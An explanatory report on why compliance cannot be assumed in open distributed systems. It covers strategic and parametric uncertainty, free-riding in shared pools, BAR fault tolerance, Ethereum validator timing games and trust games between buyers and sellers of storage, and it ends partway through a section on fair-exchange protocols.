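# Why compliance cannot be assumed in open distributed systems: strategic and parametric uncertainty among self-interested agents

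## Closed systems, open systems and the two uncertainties

A distributed system is a set of computers that exchange messages over a network to do a job together, such as storing files, matching buyers with sellers or balancing the load on a power grid. Computer scientists often call the active parts agents. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, note that researchers have used the word for everything from people to simple rules. Here, an agent is a program, or a person acting through one, that decides for itself what to do.

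Every such system has rules. Some set the format of messages, and others govern conduct, such as a rule that a machine must keep a file it has accepted. Agents also make agreements with one another under those rules. Compliance means doing what the rules and agreements require.

A buyer wants a backup copy of her photographs outside her house, and a stranger offers space on his machine for a month. Her program pays in advance and sends the file. Through his program, the seller promises to keep the file and return it on request. Once she has paid, the buyer depends on what happens on a machine she has never seen.

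Economists describe what each side gets from this exchange in terms of utility. *Institutionenökonomik* (Voigt, 2009), a German textbook on the economics of institutions, defines utility as the capacity of a good to satisfy needs, and includes non-monetary benefits such as the esteem of one's neighbours. This example counts only money. Suppose that a month of safe storage is worth 10 euros to the buyer, that it costs the seller 4 euros in disk space and electricity, and that the price is 7 euros. If the seller keeps the file, each side gains 3 euros, and social welfare, in its simplest form the sum of everyone's utility, rises by 6. If the seller takes the money and deletes the file at once, the seller gains 7 euros and the buyer loses 7. Social welfare is then unchanged, rather than 6 euros higher as it would have been after an honest exchange.

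A designer who cares about the whole system looks at the 6 euros. A self-interested agent chooses what serves its own or its owner's goals, whatever the effect on the whole, so it compares 7 euros with 3. Whether anyone can rely on compliance depends a good deal on which kind of agent the system contains and who decides that.

### Who may join, and who writes the code

In a closed distributed system, the buyer and the seller might be two computers in the same company. The company's technical staff bought both machines, wrote the backup program that runs on them and decided which machines belong to the network. If the seller loses files, somebody reads its logs and repairs it. In an open distributed system, the same exchange might take place over the internet, where people who have never met rent disk space to one another through programs of their own.

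| | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Only agents that the designer admits | Agents of any owner, who may also withdraw them |
| Who writes the code | The designer, or people under the designer's control | Each owner separately |
| Whose goals count | The designer's | Each owner's own |
| What the designer can inspect | The code, memory and logs of every agent | The messages that pass between agents, and whatever owners disclose |

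In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) expected computer applications to develop from subsystems that different groups had built independently. Their reasons included competition, economics, geographical distance, and differing goals and responsibilities. The subsystems would have no global objects in common and would share only the ability to communicate.

Hewitt's essay *The challenge of open systems* (1990) gives three properties of open systems. They change continuously, because people keep adding computers, users and software. Their members deal with each other at arm's length, without direct access to each other's internal information, so decisions have to be made in many places at once. And the knowledge of different members is always inconsistent, because nobody can update all of it at the same time. All three properties affect the buyer of storage. She cannot look at the seller's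 disk, and the free space in the seller's advertisement may have filled up an hour ago.

Hewitt is mostly concerned with conflicting knowledge and concepts rather than dishonesty. An honest seller with an out-of-date advertisement can cause such a conflict. Later writers built self-interest into the definition of an open system. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008) defines an agent system as open when outsiders do not know how its members work inside, when the members are self-interested and need not share a notion of the common good, and when their interactions can always have results that nobody anticipated. Artikis and Pitt add that what is the case in such a system need not match what ought to be the case. Their examples include electronic markets and peer-to-peer networks, in which users' machines serve one another.

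Openness in this sense is a matter of degree. In Artikis and Pitt's work, members enter and leave through a procedure that assigns them roles, so an open system can still regulate who enters. Agents with different owners may also run on one operator's platform, which gives that operator considerable control. *Governing Agents on the Web (Blue Sky Ideas)* considers the harder case of extending rules and institutions for agents from a single controlled platform to the World Wide Web, where no operator has that control.

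### The benevolence assumption

Distributed artificial intelligence, the field that first studied groups of problem-solving programs, began with closed systems. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, surveyed its early methods. In one of them, the Contract Net protocol, an agent that cannot do a task alone announces it to the network, other agents bid for it, and the first agent awards it to the most suitable bidder. The approach generally assumed that any agent with the ability and the free time would be willing to do the work. In another method, result sharing, agents with partial views of a problem send each other their partial solutions and expect nothing in return.

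This is sensible within the company's backup network, where machines have no reason to exaggerate. A machine announces that it needs room for a file, three others report their free space, and the file goes to the one with the most. If the same protocol runs among strangers who are paid for storage, bids may be false, and the seller with the least space may claim the most.

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this habit of thought the "benevolent agent assumption". They wrote that virtually all researchers in the field had supposed that agents have identical or at least non-conflicting goals. They thought this severely restricted the use of the results, and they gave examples that the assumption could not cover. Two automated secretaries arranging a meeting should each represent their own owner's wishes. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may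 meet while on different missions, and even vehicles from opposing armies may both prefer to avoid a fight for now.

Rosenschein and Genesereth had already begun to work without the assumption, together with Matthew Ginsberg. Their paper *Cooperation without Communication* (1984) gave each agent its own payoffs and let it choose a move without exchanging messages with the others. The three hoped to prove that rational agents would never settle on a combination of moves that left every one of them worse off than some other combination, but they could not. Rosenschein and Genesereth attributed the failure to the lack of communication, because agents that cannot exchange messages have no way to pick the same combination when several are equally good for everybody.

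Their 1985 remedy was a procedure for making deals. Each agent submits an offer group, the set of joint moves (one action for each agent) that it is willing to accept. Any joint move that appears in every agent's offer group belongs to the deal. If there are several, a fair arbiter selects one and informs the agents. If there are none, each agent makes a move it chose beforehand.

In the storage example, the buyer can pay or not, and the seller can store the file or not. The buyer would most like to have the file stored without paying, which is worth 10 euros to her, but she would also accept paying and having it stored, which is worth 3. The seller would most like to be paid without storing the file, for a gain of 7, but would also accept being paid and storing it, for a gain of 3. The two offer groups overlap in exactly one joint move, so the deal is that the buyer pays and the seller stores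 the file.

This procedure let Rosenschein and Genesereth prove a version of the result that they could not prove before. It applies when each agent assumes that the others' offers are rational and fixed in advance. If one joint move gives every agent less than another joint move does, each agent then has a rational offer group that excludes the worse move.

The proof also assumes that promises are binding, which matters a great deal for the buyer. Once the agents know the outcome, they "are all compelled" to carry out their parts. The seller would still be 4 euros better off deleting the file, but the model does not allow it. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore gave up the assumption that agents want the same things but kept the assumption that they do what they have agreed to do. The second assumption is about compliance, and a system needs something outside the agents' own preferences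 to make it true.

Some researchers in the field saw no need to give up shared goals. Durfee reports their reply that the agents are artificial, so builders can give them common goals if they wish. This is a fair answer for anyone who builds all the agents, but it does not help the buyer, who built only one of the two and cannot set the other's goals. Only the designer of a closed system can choose to make all its agents benevolent, and the disagreement seems to be largely about which systems each side had in mind.

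Even there it has limits. Durfee's example is specialists in marketing, design and manufacture who all want to produce a good, profitable car but disagree about how, because their knowledge and preferences differ. By the time of his survey, other researchers had gone further in the opposite direction, and he cites work by Zlotkin and Rosenschein on agents that lie to one another.

### Open membership and private goals

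Tina Balke's *A Taxonomy for Ensuring Institutional Compliance in Utility Computing* (2009, Dagstuhl Seminar Proceedings 9121) brings these strands together. Utility computing is the sale of computing power or storage on demand, much as a power company sells electricity, so the storage example is a small case of it. Balke begins by observing that distributed systems are moving from closed to open, and that designers are ceasing to assume that agents have no goals of their own and act in the society's best interest. She argues that nobody can assume compliance under these conditions. She then classifies the ways to secure it, from regimentation, which makes violations technically impossible, to enforcement, which leaves them possible but rewards or penalizes conduct.

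That starting point involves two changes, one in who can enter the system and one in what its agents want. They often occur together, but either can occur alone, and they cause different problems.

Agents can have private goals even in a system with closed membership. Jerome Saltzer, a computer scientist at MIT, described how the units of a single organisation acquire their own computers and run them autonomously, each following its own mission. The machines still have to communicate, because inventory control needs the production department's output. Outsiders cannot join this network, but if management judged the production department by its monthly volume, the department would have a reason to record goods as finished a few days early. Inventory control would then be relying on figures that production had an incentive to misstate. The organisation would still have power over both departments,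 because it knows who they are, can inspect their machines, and can question the head of production the following month.

The opposite case is open membership with a common goal, as when rescue teams from several countries bring robots to the site of an earthquake. No single designer wrote the code, the robots arrive and leave with their teams, and nobody on the site can inspect all of them. If every team wants only to find survivors (real teams may also care about credit), a robot has no reason to report that it has searched a building when it has not. It may still fail its partners because it uses different map coordinates, runs out of battery or loses its radio link under the rubble. These are Hewitt's problems of conflicting knowledge, together with bad luck, and better equipment and common standards would solve many of them.

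Private goals therefore give agents a motive to break agreements, and open membership removes much of the knowledge and leverage a designer might have used to counter it. The buyer of storage faces both problems, because her seller gains by deleting the file and can then disappear. Such a system is also exposed to free-riding, where an agent takes what the system provides and contributes nothing, even if it has made no promise to anyone in particular.

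### Strategic and parametric uncertainty

Balke distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that a buyer faces. Strategic uncertainty is not knowing whether the partner will choose to keep the agreement. Parametric uncertainty is not knowing whether events outside both parties' control, such as a network failure, will prevent a willing partner from performing. The parties cannot remove parametric uncertainty at reasonable cost.

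The buyer could protect herself against a power cut at the seller's house by renting space from a second seller in another city. At 7 euros a copy, she would then pay 14 euros for storage worth 10 to her. Reducing the risk this way is technically possible but costs more than the storage is worth, so she has to accept the risk or go without the storage.

Balke took both terms from institutional economics, which studies the rules under which people trade and what those rules cost. She cites textbooks by Voigt and Jörn Martiensen, as well as the economic historian Douglass North. Voigt's wording, in the second edition of his book, is broader than hers. For him, strategic uncertainty exists whenever the result of one's action also depends on what at least one other actor does. Parametric uncertainty exists when the result depends on natural events, such as rain or snow.

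On Voigt's definition, the buyer would face strategic uncertainty even with a perfectly honest seller, because her result still depends on the seller's action. On Balke's, she faces it only to the extent that the seller might choose to break the agreement. Voigt's own examples show the difference. In one, two strangers want to exchange a good whose quality neither can check on the spot. In another, two students founding a firm each wonder how to avoid being cheated by the other. Both also fit Balke's definition. In Voigt's remaining example, two cars approach each other on a road too narrow for them to pass at full speed, and each driver wonders what the other will do. This case does not fit Balke's definition, because neither driver has promised anything and neither gains from a collision.

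The case of the cars is close to what game theorists usually call strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about which equilibrium the other players will choose. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only their own action. The narrow road has two equilibria, since either driver can wait while the other goes through, and both work as long as the drivers have the same one in mind. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein met the same difficulty in 1984. Talking solves it, because a driver who flashes his headlights to say "you first" has no reason to mislead. Talking helps the buyer of storage much less, because a seller who intends to delete the file will make the same promise to keep it as an honest seller. From here on, this report uses "strategic uncertainty" in Balke's narrower sense of doubt about whether the partner will keep the agreement.

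Some failures fit neither of Balke's terms comfortably. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems*, write that the members of an open system may fail to conform to its specification inadvertently or by choice. Deliberate non-conformity is Balke's strategic case. Inadvertent failure includes outside events such as power cuts and broken cables, but it also includes a bug in the seller's program or the loss of an old disk that the seller had put off replacing. In these last two cases, no outside event caused the loss and no one decided to cheat. Such carelessness falls between the two uncertainties, and a buyer who finds her file missing will often be unable to tell whether the cause was cheating, an outside event or carelessness.

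Voigt recounts the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight introduced in the 1920s. Under risk, people can list the possible states of the world and give each one a probability, so they can calculate what to expect from a decision. Under uncertainty, they cannot do this because they cannot foresee all the states. In Knight's terms, a buyer who knows that one seller in ten cheats and that one machine in fifty fails each month faces two risks. A buyer who has just joined a new storage network has no such figures, and any model that includes them makes her problem easier than it is.

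Institutional economists describe the damage that strategic uncertainty does when nothing restrains it. Voigt observes that some exchanges do not take place. People who cannot form expectations about what others will do plan over short periods and keep mostly to trades in which both sides hand over their goods at the same time. They specialise less and end up poorer. Storage cannot be traded this way, because the service consists of keeping something for a month.

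In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North argued that a party who fears that the other will defect adds a risk premium to the cost of the transaction. The premium depends on how likely defection is and how much that party would lose from it. He held that through most of history this premium was large enough to prevent complex exchange, meaning trade between strangers that is spread over time and distance.

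In the storage example, if the buyer thinks there is a one in five chance of being cheated, the promise of storage is worth 8 euros to her instead of 10, and a price she would accept can still cover an honest seller's cost of 4. If she puts the chance at two in three, the promise is worth about 3.30 euros to her. That is less than the seller's cost, so no price suits them both and they do not trade, even though both would have kept their word.

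## Why a self-interested agent departs from the rules

A seller who deletes a file harms one buyer, who finds out when she asks for it back. Many open systems have no buyers or sellers. Their members put disk space, bandwidth or battery power into a common pool and draw on it when they need to. The main rule is that everybody contributes, and an agent that free-rides breaks it by using the pool without contributing.

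### Free-riding on a shared pool

Suppose ten households back up their files on one another's machines. The backup program cuts every file into pieces and spreads copies over all the disks in the pool, so each extra disk makes everyone's backup a little safer. A disk costs its owner 4 euros a month to run and is worth 1 euro a month to each of the ten households. The rule requires every household to keep one disk switched on.

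If all ten households obey, each gets 10 euros' worth of safety for 4 euros, so each gains 6 euros and the group gains 60. If one household switches its disk off, it saves 4 euros and loses 1 euro's worth of safety, so this free rider's gain rises from 6 euros to 9. The other nine households lose 1 euro each, and the group's total gain falls from 60 euros to 54.

The sum comes out the same way whatever the other households do:

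| Other households contributing | This household's gain if it contributes | This household's gain if it does not | Group total if it contributes | Group total if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 30 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The household is always 3 euros better off with its disk switched off, so it does not need to guess how the others will behave. If all ten households act on this, the pool is empty and each gets nothing instead of 6 euros. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

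The general condition is short. Let *b* be the value of one contribution to the whole group, *c* its cost to the contributor and *n* the number of members who share the value equally. The group gains from the contribution if *b* is greater than *c*. The contributor gets back only *b*/*n*, so a self-interested member contributes only if *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. The rule is good for the group and bad for each member whenever

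*b*/*n* < *c* < *b*.

Here *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. If two households shared the 10 euros, each would get back 5 euros for its 4 and would contribute without any rule. With three households the return drops to about 3.30 euros, which is less than the contribution costs, so self-interest no longer favours contributing. In some pools a contribution becomes more valuable as membership grows, because every newcomer benefits too. That raises the group's gain from each disk, but the disk's owner still gets back only 1 euro.

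Balke (2011), in *Towards the Governance of Open Distributed Grids*, studied this dilemma in wireless mobile grids. In such a grid, nearby phones cooperate over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which uses less energy than the link to the operator's mast. Users get faster data and longer battery life, and the operator's network carries less traffic. But everything a phone does for the others drains its own battery, so its owner does best by taking help and giving none. If a substantial number of users did that, the grid would fail for everyone. According to Balke, the mobile phone industry doubted the idea despite the large theoretical energy savings, mainly because it expected users not to cooperate.

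### Broken machines and selfish owners

Engineers already had methods for coping with machines that misbehave. The most demanding is Byzantine fault tolerance, which is designed to handle a faulty machine that may do anything, including sending different answers to different partners. The usual defence is redundancy, in which several machines do the same job and compare results so that the correct ones outvote the faulty ones.

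This works only while the faulty machines remain a small enough minority. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup system that can tolerate up to (*n* − 2)/3 faulty nodes out of *n*, where a node is a machine on the network together with whoever controls it. In a network of 50 nodes, the limit is 16.

The Byzantine model counts every deviation as a fault and needs a limit on the number of faults. Such a limit is reasonable for disks that wear out, because one dead disk does not make the next one more likely to die. Aiyer and colleagues objected that selfish behaviour is different because all the nodes have the same motive. If 50 households run a backup pool and each gains 3 euros a month by switching its disk off, there is no reason to expect only 16 of them to do it. A more tolerant voting scheme would not help, because it would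 still need enough nodes that follow the rules to outvote the others.

Models that contain only selfish nodes have the opposite weakness. They predict what each node will do from its interests, and a single broken node that acts against its own interests can upset the prediction for everyone. Aiyer and colleagues therefore put both into one model, together with a third kind of node, and named it BAR after the three:

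- Byzantine nodes may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason, for instance because of a crash, a wrong setting, an intruder or malice.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even when they would do better by departing from it.
- Rational nodes depart from the protocol if, and only if, this increases their net benefit. The calculation includes costs such as storage, bandwidth and electricity, as well as the threat of a fine.

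In the backup pool, a household whose disk has failed is Byzantine, and one that leaves its disk on at a loss of 3 euros is altruistic. A rational household switches its disk off, but would switch it back on if contributing became worth over 3 euros more to it. A designer can therefore influence rational nodes by changing their incentives, which does not work on broken ones.

Whether a node counts as rational or Byzantine depends on what the designer knows about its goals. Aiyer and colleagues count a node as Byzantine if it pursues a goal that the designer left out of the model, such as pleasure in harming others. Designers overlooked a goal in SETI@home, a project in which volunteers' computers analysed data for scientists. Shneidman and Parkes (2003), in *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks*, recount that some volunteers altered the software to overstate the work it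 had done because they wanted a higher place on the project's public leader board. A designer who had thought of the leader board would have classed these volunteers as rational and could have changed the scoring, while one who had thought only about electricity bills would have seen their behaviour as a random fault.

Aiyer and colleagues designed their backup system on the assumption that every node was either rational or Byzantine, with no altruists, and wrote the protocol so that following it was in a rational node's interest. Their prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes and could recover the data after three of the nodes had failed. However, they built the system for groups such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory, and they assumed that a trusted authority decides who joins and gives each member one identity. They say the system is not meant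 for open membership, where one person could join under enough names to exceed the limit on faulty nodes.

### Three places where a node can deviate

A designer needs to know where a selfish node might depart from the protocol. In *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, Shneidman and Parkes (2004) divided the required actions that affect other nodes into revealing information, passing on messages and computing.

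One example is a network that has to choose one machine for a heavy calculation. The designer wants the most powerful machine, so the program has all the machines report their power and then agree on a winner. The designer's program contains no errors, yet the network keeps choosing a weak machine. The owner of the most powerful one has altered its copy of the program to report a low figure, because winning would take computing time from the owner's own jobs.

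An agent that is paid for its work can also gain by lying about private information, such as its costs. The internet consists of separate networks, run by universities and companies, that carry one another's traffic. Shneidman and Parkes describe packets traveling from X to Z through two networks, D and C. Each network's true cost is 1 per packet, so the route costs 2. If C claims a cost of 5, the route appears to cost 6, and the traffic moves to another route whose true cost is higher than 2. C loses those packets but may still earn more overall because it carries traffic from D to Z at a higher price, while everyone else pays for the worse route.

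A node can also gain by not passing on messages. In the 2003 paper, Shneidman and Parkes imagine an auctioneer on a peer-to-peer network who asks three direct neighbours to spread the announcement of an auction. Only three bids arrive, one from each neighbour, because none of them wanted more competition and so none passed the announcement on. Similarly, in a storage network that relays requests from machine to machine, a seller can answer a buyer's request without forwarding it, so that the buyer never hears from a cheaper seller further along.

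The third kind of task is computing. A storage network might require each seller's machine to read every stored file once a week, calculate a short fingerprint of it and report whether the fingerprint still matches. A seller can save time and electricity by reporting a match every week without reading the files. In the routing example, each network keeps its own tally of what it owes the others for carrying its packets, and it would profit from a tally that is too low.

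A design that prevents one of these deviations can still allow the others. In 2002, Joan Feigenbaum and three colleagues designed payments for the routing problem under which no network could gain by misstating its cost. But the networks themselves calculated the prices and passed on the messages, and the design assumed they would do both honestly. Shneidman and Parkes removed that assumption by having each network's neighbours repeat its calculations and a bank compare the results. They proved that no network would then gain by deviating in any of the three ways, or in several at once. The proof assumes a bank that everyone trusts and that always follows the rules, and an open system may not have one.

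Deviations also differ in how much evidence they leave. Aiyer and colleagues note that if a node signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data in another signed message, the two messages together prove that it broke the promise. If the node never answers, an outsider cannot tell whether it is withholding the file or the accuser is lying. A self-interested node that anticipates this will prefer not answering to returning the wrong data.

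Aiyer and colleagues, like Shneidman and Parkes, assume that a node follows the protocol if deviating would gain it nothing. This keeps a small part of the benevolence assumption that Rosenschein and Genesereth criticised, but it seems fair, since altering a program takes effort.

### What early file-sharing networks showed

On Gnutella, an early peer-to-peer network, people could copy files from one another's disks without sharing any of their own. In a 2000 study by Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman, 70 percent of nodes seemed to free-ride. Shneidman and Parkes cite this as a reason not to treat selfish nodes as faults to detect and ignore, because that would mean ignoring most of the network.

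The figure does not show why people shared nothing. They may have been saving bandwidth, but they may also have had nothing that others wanted, or never have opened the settings menu. Kazaa, another file-sharing program, gives clearer evidence that owners cared about how much of their machines' resources the network used. It let people with powerful machines opt out of support work for the network that would have used their processor and bandwidth. Users could make this selfish choice within the software, without writing any code.

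### Validators that delay their blocks

Ethereum allows much more exact measurement because its machines leave timestamped public records. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent machines, called validators, maintain together. Anyone can run a validator after depositing at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency.

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator to propose the next block of transactions, and a committee of other validators votes on it. The specification requires the proposer to release the block at the start of the slot. Committee members vote when they see a valid block or four seconds into the slot, whichever comes first, so the proposer can release the block somewhat late and still receive their votes.

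Waiting pays because whoever arranges the transactions in a block can profit from their order, for example by buying something just before a large purchase pushes up its price. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Most proposers leave the arranging to specialist builders, who bid for the right to fill the block. The bids reach the proposer through an optional program, MEV-Boost, and tend to rise as more transactions come in.

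A late block can reduce other validators' rewards. *MEV Timing Games*, a guide from the Ethereum tracking site beaconcha.in, describes a proposer that releases its block two and a half seconds late. Most of the committee sees the block in time, but one validator has not received it after four seconds and votes for the previous block. That validator loses part of its reward although it did nothing wrong, while the late proposer keeps the higher bid. Ethereum can confiscate deposits for some offences, but not for lateness. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) says such delays often create a prisoner's dilemma among validators, like the one in the backup pool.

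Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh, Thiery and colleagues (2023), in *Time is Money*, collected more than 150 million bids that builders had sent through one relay (a go-between that forwards bids to proposers) from 4 March to 11 April 2023. Bids rose by 0.0065 ether for every second of waiting, or roughly 23 dollars at January 2025 prices, which gave proposers a reason to delay signing their blocks. Proposers signed late, at a median of 774 milliseconds into the slot. But in a sample of 1,241 slots, the signing process itself took a median of 418 milliseconds, about three quarters of the time between a bid becoming available and the signature. The researchers concluded that most of the delay came from slow signing rather than from proposers holding out for higher bids.

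Some operators have since acted on it. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) includes data from July and August 2024 in which the staking company Kiln proposed its blocks very late and missed more slots than any other proposer. Waiting too long can lead to missed slots, since a block that too few validators see in time may earn nothing. The clearest evidence of intent comes from another blockchain, Solana. Blockworks' *Behind the scenes of Solana's slow validator problem* reports that Kiln's co-founder Ernest Oppetit admitted the company had delayed blocks there for a period and said it had stopped. A Blockworks analyst added that the validators with the most noticeable delays tended to run modified versions of a common client program.

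More recent Ethereum data don't always show why a block was late. Robust Incentives Group's *An analysis of attestation timings in a 6-s slot* found that, in a week of slots from August 2025, one block in twenty arrived more than 3.3 seconds into its slot. Blocks usually crossed the network in less than a second once a relay had published them, so most of the late ones must have been published late. Some of these delays could be accidental, because a slow relay, a distant server or modest hardware can add a few hundred milliseconds. For this reason, beaconcha.in treats a consistent pattern of long delays, rather than a single late block, as a sign of intent.

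ethPandaOps' *Timing Games* (2026) looked for such patterns in the week of 13 to 20 January 2026. It compared each operator's median arrival time with the average and flagged operators that were more than about two standard deviations late. Of 453 operators, 18 crossed that line and 297 were faster than average. Among those listed as having proposed enough blocks to matter, only two crossed it. These scores are relative, so if most operators delayed their blocks by the same amount, none of them would stand out. They also count a company with thousands of validators as one operator, the same as a person with a single machine.

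Even with these reservations, consistent lateness on this scale seems limited to a minority, almost three years after *Time is Money* estimated what it was worth. Self-interest may explain part of the restraint, because being on time may be the safer way for a small operator to make money. A proposer needs at least 40 percent of the committee's votes to be sure of keeping its block. *On Proposer Timing Games and Economies of Scale* estimates that an operator with 30 percent of all validators can wait 0.8 seconds longer than one with 5 percent, presumably because more of the voters are its own machines.

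### Default software and goodwill

The restraint of 2023 is harder to explain that way, and it is not an isolated case. Shneidman and Parkes concede that many peer-to-peer systems work although their designers ignored selfish behaviour. They suggest that many people run the standard program unchanged because writing or finding a selfish version is too much trouble, and that others enjoy providing something everyone can use. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues likewise credit the default settings of Ethereum's software with keeping validators to a common schedule, and they suspect that some proposers did not know about the extra money or felt bound by social norms.

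This is evidence against the assumption that agents take every euro they can get. It also matters in practice, because a shared pool can survive a good deal of free-riding. If only five of the ten households keep their disks on, each of the five is still 1 euro better off than with no pool, and the five free riders gain 5 euros each. A designer might reasonably decide that catching the free riders would cost more than it would bring in.

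Participants' goodwill, though, depends on how much revenue it costs them. In *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participant Altruism*, Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein (2026) tried to count Ethereum's altruists. They started with the 600,115 validators that had proposed a block between January and April 2025 and excluded any that showed signs of putting revenue first. About 92 percent had used MEV-Boost at least once. Others shared a payment address with validators that used it, received money from builders, or included transactions that had never circulated publicly. After these exclusions, at most 1.36 percent of the validators remained.

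This test seems strict, since MEV-Boost is permitted and very common, yet anyone who has ever used it does not count as an altruist. Spiesberger and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the proposer signs a block it has not seen and leaves the builder free to exclude or exploit other people's transactions. They expect that a validator which accepts this for money would also accept a bribe. Their figure is best read as an upper limit on how many validators have a record suggesting that they would refuse one.

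Together with the timing data, the figure suggests that much of the compliance is due to convenience. Over 90 percent of these validators took the extra income that came with a ready-made program, while far fewer seem to have pursued the income from delay, which requires good connections, some skill and a willingness to risk losing the block. What is convenient can change quickly, because once one programmer writes a selfish version of the software, everyone else can download it as easily as the standard one.

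The membership of an open system also changes. Spiesberger and colleagues identified 12.5 percent of the oldest group of validators as possible altruists, compared with less than 0.2 percent of the most recent group. Many of the oldest group joined before there was much MEV to earn. Early members may be enthusiasts, and a designer who relies on measurements of their conduct is relying on a shrinking share of the membership.

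Some designs depend heavily on the share of validators who are altruistic. Several proposals would protect Ethereum's users by giving a committee of validators a say in which transactions go into a block. They assume that at least one member is altruistic and will resist bribes. If 9 percent of validators are altruistic, a random committee of 16 has a 78 percent chance of containing at least one. If 1.4 percent are, the chance is about 20 percent, and Spiesberger and colleagues calculate that raising it to 83.5 percent would take 128 members.

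A designer can still benefit from obedient nodes without assuming that every node is obedient. Shneidman and Parkes propose designs that rely on some proportion of obedient nodes without knowing which ones they are, and suggest adding a few obedient nodes to check on the rest. This can work for a committee or a pool, which needs only enough good members, but the buyer of storage needs one particular stranger to be honest. Even if she knew that most sellers keep their customers' files, she would have to pay her 7 euros before finding out whether hers did.

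## Why a two-party exchange leaves one side exposed

The buyer pays before she knows whether the seller will deliver what was agreed, because one side has to go first. The purchase has four steps: agreement, payment, delivery and checking. Each side's potential gain from walking away changes from one step to the next.

### Who can walk away, and with what

After the two parties agree but before anything changes hands, either can leave and lose only a little time. But the agreement can still restrict one side more than the other. In *Fair Exchange*, Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a seller who signs a letter saying that the buyer will own a property, and owe the price, as soon as the buyer signs it too. The deal is fair in that the buyer cannot get the property without owing the money. But he can sign whenever he likes, and until he does, the seller cannot sell to anyone else. A storage seller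 who signed such an offer would have to keep disk space free for a customer who might never sign.

Once the buyer has paid 7 euros for disk space, the seller has the money and has spent nothing. Balke and Eymann (2009), in *Using Institutions to Bridge the Trust-Gap in Utility Computing Markets*, describe how a seller then cheats by rejecting the buyer's requests or leaving them unanswered until they time out.

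The seller has to store the file for the whole month. Two weeks in, an honest seller has spent 2 of his 4 euros, so deleting the file now would save him only the other 2. The buyer's loss from a deletion need not shrink as his saving does, because if her own disk fails in the third week, the first two weeks of storage won't help her recover the file.

At the end of the month, the buyer asks for the file and compares it with a fingerprint she took before sending it. Not every purchase can be checked this exactly. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that a promise that software will have "high performance" is too vague to test formally. But even with an exact check, the buyer only learns what she has lost, because the seller already has her money.

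Checking also gives the buyer a chance to cheat. If she can reverse her payment, as some credit card customers can, she might collect her file, claim it never came and take back the 7 euros. Pagnia and colleagues describe a similar problem with goods that lose their value quickly. Only the receiver knows when such an item arrived, so nobody else can tell whether a complaint about lateness is true.

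The two could agree that the buyer pays at the end instead. The seller would then spend 4 euros on a month of storage, and the buyer could take her file and leave without paying. He could not recover the month of disk space. Changing the order of the steps therefore moves the exposure from the buyer to the seller without removing it.

### The trust game

Game theorists reduce such an exchange to a trust game, in which a first mover risks something and a second mover then rewards or exploits the trust. In Balke and Eymann's version the buyer decides whether to pay, and if she does, the seller decides whether to deliver. Their full model also has outside failures and sellers with an inner reluctance to cheat. Without those additions, and with example values for the two symbols, the payoffs are:

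| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer does not pay | *s* = 0.4 | 0 |
| The buyer pays and the seller delivers | 1 | 1 |
| The buyer pays and the seller cheats | 0 | *r* = 1.5 |

Each side's payoffs are on a separate scale, with honest trade set to 1, so it makes no sense to add the buyer's payoff to the seller's. The numbers would fit a month of storage that is worth 15 euros to the buyer, costs the seller 2 euros and sells for 6. The buyer gets storage worth 15 euros if the seller is honest, keeps her 6 euros if she does not trade, and has nothing if the seller cheats. Dividing these values by 15 gives 1, 0.4 and 0. The seller gains 4 euros from honest trade and 6 from cheating, and dividing by 4 gives 1 and 1.5.

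At the earlier price of 7 euros, *s* would be 0.7 and *r* about 2.3. Balke and Eymann keep *s* below 0.5 to limit the number of cases they have to analyse, but the basic game has the same outcome with either set of figures.

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last move. Suppose that the buyer has paid and that the seller cares only about his own payoff. He gets 1 for delivering and 1.5 for cheating, so he cheats. The buyer can work this out too, so she knows that paying will leave her with 0. Not paying will leave her with 0.4, so she does not pay.

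The buyer gets 0.4 and the seller gets 0, although each would have got 1 from an honest trade. The seller loses the sale because he is free to cheat. He would be better off if he could make cheating impossible before she decides, but a promise does not do that, because once she has paid, he would still get 1.5 by cheating and 1 by trading honestly.

In the backup pool, each household did better by not contributing, whatever the others did. The buyer of storage has no such temptation, since she would gladly pay a seller who was going to deliver. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, call this a unilateral trust problem and the prisoner's dilemma a bilateral one. (Their *r* is the payoff for honesty, not for cheating.) In a unilateral problem, it is enough to change what the second mover will do, because the first mover then has no reason to be cautious.

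This solution holds for any *s* above 0 and any *r* above 1, which shows how crude the model is. In the model, a seller who could gain 1 percent by cheating would cheat as surely as one who could double his profit, but real sellers may not bother for 1 percent. The model also assumes that the buyer is certain the seller is purely selfish, and that the two deal only once, with nobody watching. That last assumption suits what Güth and Kliemt call a large transactions' system, where there are too many possible partners for anyone to keep track of how all the others behave.

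### Why a better protocol does not remove the exposure

In a shop, the customer can hold on to her banknote until the shopkeeper lets go of the goods. Pagnia and colleagues explain why it is hard to write a network protocol that works the same way. Delivering anything digital means sending many bits, which takes time, and either party can stop partway through.

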